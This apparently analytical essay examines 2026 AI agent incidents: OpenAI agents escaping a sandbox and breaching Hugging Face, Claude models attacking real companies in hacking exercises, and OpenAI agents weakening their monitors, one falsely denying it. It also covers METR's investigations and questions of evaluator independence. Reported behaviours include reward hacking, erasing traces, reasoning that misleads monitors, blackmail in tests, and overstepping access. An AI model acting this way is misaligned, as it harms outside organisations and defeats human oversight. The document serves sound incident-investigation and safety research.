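OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later tested this claim by replaying the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

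The claim is plausible. Agents in METR's transcripts often discuss hacking and cheating openly, so a program that reads their reasoning would have had plenty to find. But a replay of a known incident is an easy test. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the system in the replay included those improvements, the exercise was like a red-team retest that uses only the old attacks. OpenAI's reports also don't give the system's false-alarm rate, which matters to the people it alerts at night.

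The alert could have protected Hugging Face but, going by OpenAI's own table, would probably have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service. A Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data to the agents at 04:38 UTC on July 11. An alert a little over 30 hours earlier would have come on the evening of July 9. By then the agents had been reaching the internet for almost two days, and at 08:30 that morning they had broken into an application the customer was running on Modal.

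No outsider appears to have checked the claim. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or plans. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company, validated "key findings", but does not say this claim was one of them. An independent tester could replay the transcripts, mixed with ordinary ones, and report when the first alert came and how many false alarms there were.

An incident in September offers somewhat better evidence, since it was new to the monitoring system. According to Business Today, a model in training got onto the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This account also comes from OpenAI. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but kept the test running.

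### Critics and OpenAI's reasons

Calls for a full account began soon after the disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a question about how the model had rationalised its behaviour, and OpenAI promised a public technical report. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that the head of Hugging Face asked for "radical transparency" and the release of details for others in the industry to study.

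Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the report's transparency but thought real trust in the company's people would be better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found some good practical measures in the plan but little deep reflection. He also objected that the report included almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either".

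The complaint about the models is fair of the technical report but less fair of the three publications together, since OpenAI's companion post and METR's report both quote the agents at length. The complaint about employees applies to all three. METR had no mandate to ask why staff made their decisions, and OpenAI does not give their reasons.

OpenAI's stated reason is that the report concentrates on technical lessons, while a separate review of how the company responds to misbehaviour in training and testing continues. It had apparently not published that review by early October. The technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post admits a mistake by saying that they "should have". An official postmortem ought to use the stronger wording, particularly if the company has already accepted it elsewhere.

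OpenAI doesn't mention legal risk as a reason for saying so little about its staff, but it had reason to worry about being sued. Outside lawyers took part in the response, and CrowdStrike was assisting them. California's attorney general has since sued the company, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports. He alleges that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. A frank account of what employees knew on May 26 and June 27 would be relevant to that allegation, and OpenAI wrote its postmortem without the protection given to aviation safety investigations.

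### Reports since August

The August report came 36 days after the first disclosure, and later events suggest that it is closer to a preliminary report in aviation than to a final one. OpenAI has gone on to search roughly 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity by its agents and has informed more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company expects the review to take months and still regards the attack on Hugging Face as the most severe case it has found. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* adds that a notice doesn't necessarily mean agents broke into the organisation's systems.

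SGGP also describes an October 1 report by the cybersecurity company Asymmetric Security, which found that OpenAI's agents had tried to erase traces of their activity after accessing government websites without authorisation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and METR had found little sign that agents wanted to hide from people, as opposed to automated graders and security checks. These findings concern different events, and an agent may delete traces without intending to hide them from people. Still, METR examined only one week of one test, so its finding on concealment may not hold for the rest of the activity that OpenAI is now searching.

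## Tracing an incident back to a model's training

METR worked out what OpenAI's agents were trying to learn when they attacked Hugging Face, but it did not establish how training had produced agents that would attack another company to get that information.

Engineers can often trace an ordinary software failure to a faulty line of code. The software that erased Google's disks, for example, had misread an empty list of machines. An engineer can give that code an empty list again, watch it fail in the same way, then change the line and watch it work. This test proves that the line was one cause of the failure, though Card would object that it was only one among many.

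A large AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps, so investigators won't find a line of code that instructs it to break into a server. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a huge number of tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the scoring has a gap, training can also strengthen the tendency to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. One such episode changes the weights only slightly, and later training may reinforce or undo the change. The cause may also be a combination of training changes, as OpenAI suspected when GPT-4o began flattering its users.

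A model's failure is also harder to reproduce. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. In Apollo's test, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an investigator who saw the behaviour once and repeated the task 100 times would have an 84% chance of not seeing it again.

A company can replay an incident only if it has saved the right material. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists the full transcript and a copy of the files the model was working with as the minimum. Even that may not be enough if the model used live outside services, because their responses may have changed since. Investigators may then need another model to simulate the responses.

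### A mistake or misalignment

The same post calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intent. The right fix depends on which it was. If a model deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a simple filter that requires a person's approval before any destructive command should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

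A model's action alone rarely shows whether the cause was misalignment or something harmless. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reviews ten cases of worrying behaviour that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour came from confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and it disappeared when researchers told the models which took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its goals.

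*Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same problem, recommends that investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted, then change the environment to test them. Investigators have no independent way to learn the true motive, so the paper relies on several experiments pointing to the same answer.

In one investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to add a small file to a project. A checking program blocked the change because the project was already full of errors. Kimi got around the check in 13% of runs, against its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding work. To test whether Kimi knew the user would disapprove, the researchers let it choose between a broader and a narrower review of its work. It never favoured the narrower review after cheating. The researchers found no substantial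 evidence of misalignment, but warn that Kimi might have recognised the test or not wanted to hide what it had done.

### METR's questions for an investigation

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (July 28, 2026). A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

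The investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were on, and how the models' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also find out whether the agents tried to deceive people or worked together.

METR also wants to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An agent that stopped before doing more harm may have been unwilling to continue or unable to. Investigators can't determine which from the damage in one incident, so they have to run the model in similar situations with more at stake.

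The remaining questions are about training. Did particular reinforcement learning runs strengthen the behaviour? Did it appear suddenly? Would the developer's planned fixes deal with the causes? The Decoder lists the access that this requires:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
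- interviews with staff
- permission to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

METR would ideally add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. This is the nearest equivalent to changing a line of code and rerunning the program. Goodfire, an AI research company, did something similar with OLMo 2, an open model that had picked up a harmful behaviour while training on pairs of better and worse answers. Its researchers ranked the pairs by suspected influence, then removed the top 30,000 or swapped which answer counted as better, and repeated that stage of training. They could do this because OLMo 2's release included intermediate versions of the model. Outsiders can't run such a test on a closed model without the developer's help, and repeating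 part of a frontier model's training would be expensive.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing the basic facts from narrower investigations. Companies would also need a way to decide which incidents to investigate fully. METR (2026) rates incidents by overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and by deceptiveness, which is what the agent did to avoid detection. Overreach is hard to rate early on because what the agent knew may be in dispute.

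### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's first reading of its own incidents was too lenient. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems during hacking tests, and described the cases as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called their targets simulated in their written reasoning, and Anthropic had taken that as evidence of what they believed. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew its first reading and added a fourth case.

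| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target had shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
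| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and downloaded and altered user data | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Machines set up for the exercise |

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. The same outside partner had built every environment. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, and they said there was no internet access, although a configuration error had left it open. As in AISI's tests, the filters against hacking were off.

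Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which involved a set of runs with internet access. Staff found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

It identified two recurring behaviours. One is biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, where a model keeps trying to finish the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards.

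### What the replays showed

To test what had caused the first three incidents, Anthropic cut each transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model saw, and had the model continue from there many times. In longer replays, another Claude model supplied the computer's responses, so the tested model's actions had no effect outside the simulation.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system when it saw that evidence out of context. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each computer response from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of the responses as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

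Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed Mythos 5's written reasoning much more than its actions. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added such evidence, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning included that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

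The model also seemed to become harder to stop as it kept working. A reminder to stay within scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since reading it.

The internal research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know how often it would have stopped if given longer. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945^10), but if its choices were strongly linked, it might carry on indefinitely.

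Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on permission than on evidence that the company was real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with a record showing that the business was years old. A banner forbidding access lowered the rate to about 23%, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading of pages. An explicit note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

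These methods have weaknesses, most of which Anthropic points out. Models' answers to follow-up questions depended on how the questions were worded. Other models graded most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state, and found hints that Mythos 5 sometimes registered its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, so Anthropic treats the hints as weak evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

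Mythos 5's written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the incident when the program could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. An investigator who relies mainly on a model's explanation can be misled in the same way, as Anthropic was in July.

### Searching the training

Anthropic searched the training mainly for biased reasoning. Automated classifiers found mild forms of it in about 2% to 4% of the reinforcement learning episodes of its recent models. Most commonly, the model argued that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. In Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late. The rate should have risen if training had directly rewarded this reasoning.

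Behaviour that more closely matched the incident was rarer. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had a fault that made the intended solution impossible. The surroundings were in fact simulated, as they are in much of the training, and Anthropic suspects that its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. But this habit also became less common as Mythos 5's training went on.

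Another clue came from training tasks that Anthropic had left out, in which success was impossible and only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because staff found it much more usable. That version had done slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. OpenAI faced a similar choice with the flattering GPT-4o, which people liked better despite a weak warning about it.

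That decision wasn't a clean experiment, because the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. In a more informative later test, Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider set of these alignment tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same half-trained version, scored about 4.1.

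The extra tasks seem to reduce biased reasoning, but this doesn't explain where it came from, and Anthropic names no single root cause. Mild biased reasoning during training does not reliably predict which models do badly in tests, and the models are difficult to compare because each trained on a different mix of tasks.

Biased reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation either. The finished Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on that scale, but it took a severely harmful action in only 21% of runs in a simulated version of the hacking exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Something else must have made Mythos 5 more dangerous, perhaps its persistence or its greater ability.

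Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to leave their test environments. In a simplified simulation of the July incident, none of its production models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

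Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the exercise's scope. Its standard tests now include such an exercise, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain and calls reliable auditing an unsolved problem.

### Faulty set-up or learned tendency

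Two common explanations in these cases are that the testers set up the exercise badly and that the model learned a harmful tendency in training. Investigators can distinguish between them by changing one thing at a time.

Some experiments tested the same model in a different set-up. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. It had not been given that option in the real exercise. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. Better test design would probably have prevented much of the harm in these two cases and in that of Opus 4.7, which had no instructions about scope.

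Other experiments kept the set-up and changed the model. When replayed from the point where it had committed to the malicious package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. Most of the other Claude models that Anthropic tested from the same point held back more than half the time. The set-up can't account for that difference. The comparison is imperfect because the other models were continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had begun.

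In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 again took most of the actions against outsiders, without any configuration error, which is further evidence of a tendency. Other companies' models behaved similarly in the re-creation of that test, so the cause may be common to several developers' training.

The case for a learned tendency is therefore strong for Mythos 5 and weaker for the other three models. It is unclear how far any of the simulated test results apply to real systems, and Anthropic is cautious about applying them. Whenever Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulated exercise, its reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently but had listed no findings by late November.

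Both explanations can be true of the same incident. The configuration error allowed the models to reach real companies, and the learned tendency made them more likely to attack once they had. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not address the same tendency in a later model that has internet access for a good reason.

### OpenAI's unexplained October incidents

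In early October 2026, two OpenAI agents doing internal coding work weakened systems that monitor agents, and one of them wrongly denied it. OpenAI published an account on October 20 and did not rate the incidents among its most severe. The company said it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

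OpenAI is considering whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI says both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. That resembles the biased reasoning in Anthropic's cases, but an agent that took its instructions too literally might write much the same thing. Even the false denial could have been an agent's mistake about its own work.

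OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. One useful test would be to give agents the same instructions and two equally inconvenient pieces of code, only one of which monitors them. If they removed the monitor more often, that would suggest evasion. If they removed both equally often, overzealousness would be the more likely explanation, especially if clearer instructions ended the behaviour. OpenAI has also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off several times, but those cases are weak evidence without a record of how often agents left it on.

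OpenAI is already making its monitoring harder to disable, which should help under either explanation. Whether it also needs to change the models' training depends on which one is correct. Someone following the five whys would have had to name a cause by now, so OpenAI deserves credit for leaving the question open. Its record will be complete only when it publishes the results of those tests, including any that don't show which explanation is correct.

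## Who tests and investigates, and on what terms

OpenAI is running those tests on its own agents and will decide how much of the results to publish, though it also has the most to lose if they are embarrassing. Outsiders could run the tests instead, but their terms vary widely. A security firm with a contract may get to see unreleased models but must ask before publishing, while a student with an ordinary ChatGPT account can publish without asking anyone.

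### Seven questions about independence

Whether an evaluator is independent is hard to answer in general. It is easier to ask seven narrower questions, most of which the written agreement between the evaluator and the developer should settle:

- Who chose the evaluator? A developer can pick someone it expects to be gentle.
- Who pays? A firm that depends on one client's fees has reason to keep that client happy.
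- Who sets the scope? An honest report on a narrow question can leave out everything that matters most.
- What access does the evaluator get? This includes time, data, staff interviews and use of the model itself.
- Who may redact the report, and may the evaluator reveal that they did?
- Who decides whether and when to publish?
- Does the evaluator need the developer's goodwill to get the next job?

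Evaluators with good access often do worse on the other six, because a developer will show more to people it trusts or can control. The Defense Science Board saw the same trade-off in military red teams. The table gives the usual terms for five kinds of evaluator, though individual agreements vary.

| Question | In-house team | Paid contractor | Non-profit evaluator | Government institute | Unsolicited researcher |
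|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer, by invitation | Government | The researcher |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Donors, sometimes with free use of the developer's models | Taxpayers | The researcher, an employer or a grant |
| Who sets the scope? | Managers | The contract | Both sides, though the developer can refuse | The institute, within what the developer provides | The researcher, within the product's terms of use |
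| What access? | Potentially everything | Whatever the job requires | From a few days with one model to an employee's access | Often unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | The public product |
| Who may redact? | Developer | Developer | Developer, for confidential material | The government, often after hearing the developer | Nobody |
| Who decides on publication? | Developer | Usually the developer | The evaluator, or the developer under stricter terms | The institute | The researcher |
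| Does future work depend on goodwill? | Yes, through jobs and promotions | Yes, through the next contract | Yes, through the next invitation | Partly, where developers give access voluntarily | Partly, since the developer can close an account |

Government institutes do well in the table, but the British and American ones have tested unreleased models largely because developers agreed to it. Paid contractors do second worst, after in-house teams. For example, CrowdStrike validated "key findings" for OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but readers can't tell from that phrase which findings it checked or whether it disagreed with any.

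The same questions apply when an evaluator has an incident of its own. AISI wrote the report on its own July tests, and Irregular wrote the account of its own response to the breaches in environments it had built. METR published a description of two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but nobody outside METR seems to have checked this, even though an evaluator with deep access to several AI companies is an attractive target.

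### METR and Redwood's terms at OpenAI

METR published the terms of its Hugging Face investigation in unusual detail, so readers can put the seven questions to it.

OpenAI chose the investigators, who were two METR employees and a Redwood researcher contracted by METR. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in six days. Those credits are a weak reason to doubt the findings, because they came to less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR had raised in the six months before mid-August.

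OpenAI's control over how fast METR could work mattered more than the money. It first let METR process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. At the original limit, a day's reading on the third visit would have taken up to ten days. OpenAI also had to switch off its anti-hacking filters for METR because they interfered with the analysis of the agents' transcripts.

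The two sides agreed on seven questions on July 29:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in use inside the company or intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute?

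The first six questions resemble ones in the guide to such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a fair question, since the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the required route, but it also directs attention to a test that outsiders designed. The agreement left out three other topics in METR's guide: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response.

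OpenAI also set the dates METR could examine. Fortune (2026) reported these as July 7 to July 13, while METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13. The difference mattered little because virtually all the transcripts METR received were from July 7 or later. METR saw only one from before July 6, when OpenAI wiped the agents' earlier messages. For the rest of the earlier period, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

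METR originally had two days on site. After METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for two days each time. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on that last visit. With only the original two days, METR would have had to publish a less accurate report or none.

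The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of replay Anthropic used to test why Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders.

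OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. Paraphrases make it harder for readers to judge an agent's motive, because the exact words are most of the evidence. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model.

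METR could say where OpenAI had redacted something important, and it states that there were no other important redactions. Readers have less protection against unmarked edits. OpenAI commented on drafts, and in response METR made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Only METR and OpenAI know what those edits were, though many may have been improvements.

METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its reading, and Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR worries that its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable to the agents. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.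 An open model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

### The dispute over whether this was independent

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders and call the three researchers some of the most respected in their field. But they object that a company with strong financial reasons to protect itself decided who would investigate and what they would see, and will also decide what to do about the findings. They add that the three researchers had six days for more than a thousand long transcripts. Greenblatt himself called the result, half in jest, a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the analysis.

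Other critics went further and refused to call the report independent. They argued that OpenAI could redact the text, end the arrangement at any point, or invite someone else next time, and that it gained good publicity from the word "independent" whatever the report contained.

METR had raised part of this problem in the report itself, writing that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions and thinks the exercise set a strong precedent.

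This candidly answers yes to the question about goodwill. METR's worry is reasonable as long as invitations are voluntary, because a company that expects a harsh report can choose to have no report at all. That choice also gives every developer some influence over any evaluator that hopes to be invited again. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote afterwards that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily, so the two sides of this dispute agree more than they seem to.

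OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but METR was still able to publish that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want the public to know this, which suggests that it did not use redaction simply to avoid embarrassment. The choice of questions is a bigger problem. METR could not tell readers why staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert, because the agreement did not cover that question. The report is best read as an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour, on questions and data that OpenAI approved.

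### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. METR has become the first evaluator to get nearly the same access as an Anthropic employee, though its findings on the four Claude incidents were apparently still pending in late November.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) explains why the company uses them. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and who don't own shares in the company or depend on it.

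Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story. They can't access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

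Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody intends it. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also due to test Anthropic's models, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face.

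Publication rights were the hardest point to settle. According to NDTV, Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would fill the largest gap in the Hugging Face reports, because engineers are more likely to talk about pressure from a manager when the manager can't find out who spoke.

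METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much Anthropic can still withhold. The report examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

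This was an imperfect test of the October terms. The work took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so it must have begun in August. The topic was also unusually sensitive, because competitors want to know how a company speeds up its research. Anthropic should be able to publish much more about a hacking incident, where the important evidence is what a model did and what staff knew. Still, redactions that remove most of the best evidence are hard to call narrow. METR's investigation of the four incidents will be a better test of the promise to keep redactions narrow.

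An evaluator who reads the confidential version of a report can still correct the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version it called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

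For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. It also tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see. Reviewers of incident reports could do the same with little extra work.

Much less is public about evaluators inside OpenAI. On October 22, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. These red-teaming exercises had a fixed task and end. Such exercises are useful, but they don't give testers a general right to investigate whatever worries them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published terms for permanent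 evaluators like those at Anthropic.

Security specialists disagreed about what six people can achieve. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs responds that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hopes the arrangement becomes standard.

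Krell is right that six people can't audit the whole company, but they can do far more than the Hugging Face investigators could. Three people on site for six days put in 18 person-days, which a full-time team of six matches in three days. Embedded evaluators may also learn which documents exist and whom to ask, which visitors rarely have time to do. But after months in the same office, they may come to share their hosts' assumptions. Rotating the staff, as bank regulators do, would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

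### Investigations run by lawyers

The exclusion of legally privileged information may matter most after an incident. Privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and its lawyers out of court. US law also gives some protection to documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a server log by sending it to its lawyers. But if lawyers direct the investigation, privilege may cover their interview notes, draft findings and assessment of who made which mistake. An embedded evaluator could then read every transcript of an agent's actions without seeing the company's best account of its own decisions.

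The protection is uncertain, which can make lawyers even more cautious. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank had hired the firm through its lawyers, but the court found that it would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators. A lawyer who wants to avoid the same result has reason to keep a report short, leave out recommendations and restrict it to few readers. These precautions make a postmortem less useful to the engineers who have to prevent the next incident.

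Legal caution can also affect how a company words what it publishes. For example, "we should have stopped the test" can look like an admission of negligence, while "the alert was available on June 27" states a fact. This might explain why OpenAI admitted less in its technical report than in its companion post, but there is no public evidence that lawyers chose the wording of either.

Companies have legitimate reasons to involve lawyers. A company may have to notify customers and regulators quickly, and employees may speak more openly when the conversation is confidential. It can get both benefits by keeping two files. Engineers write one file, with the timeline, logs, decisions and corrective actions, and lawyers keep their advice in the other. In the published postmortem, the company should mention any subject it left out on legal grounds, much as METR reports redactions. This won't remove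 the risk of a lawsuit, and a cautious company may still put as little as possible in the factual file.

### An accident board with legal powers

Air-accident investigators have a partial solution to the legal problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, decides how to investigate a crash and can compel people to produce evidence. It finds the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't impose penalties. Litigants can't use the board's own report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. The manufacturer and the airline may contribute technical experts, but the board excludes their lawyers and insurers.

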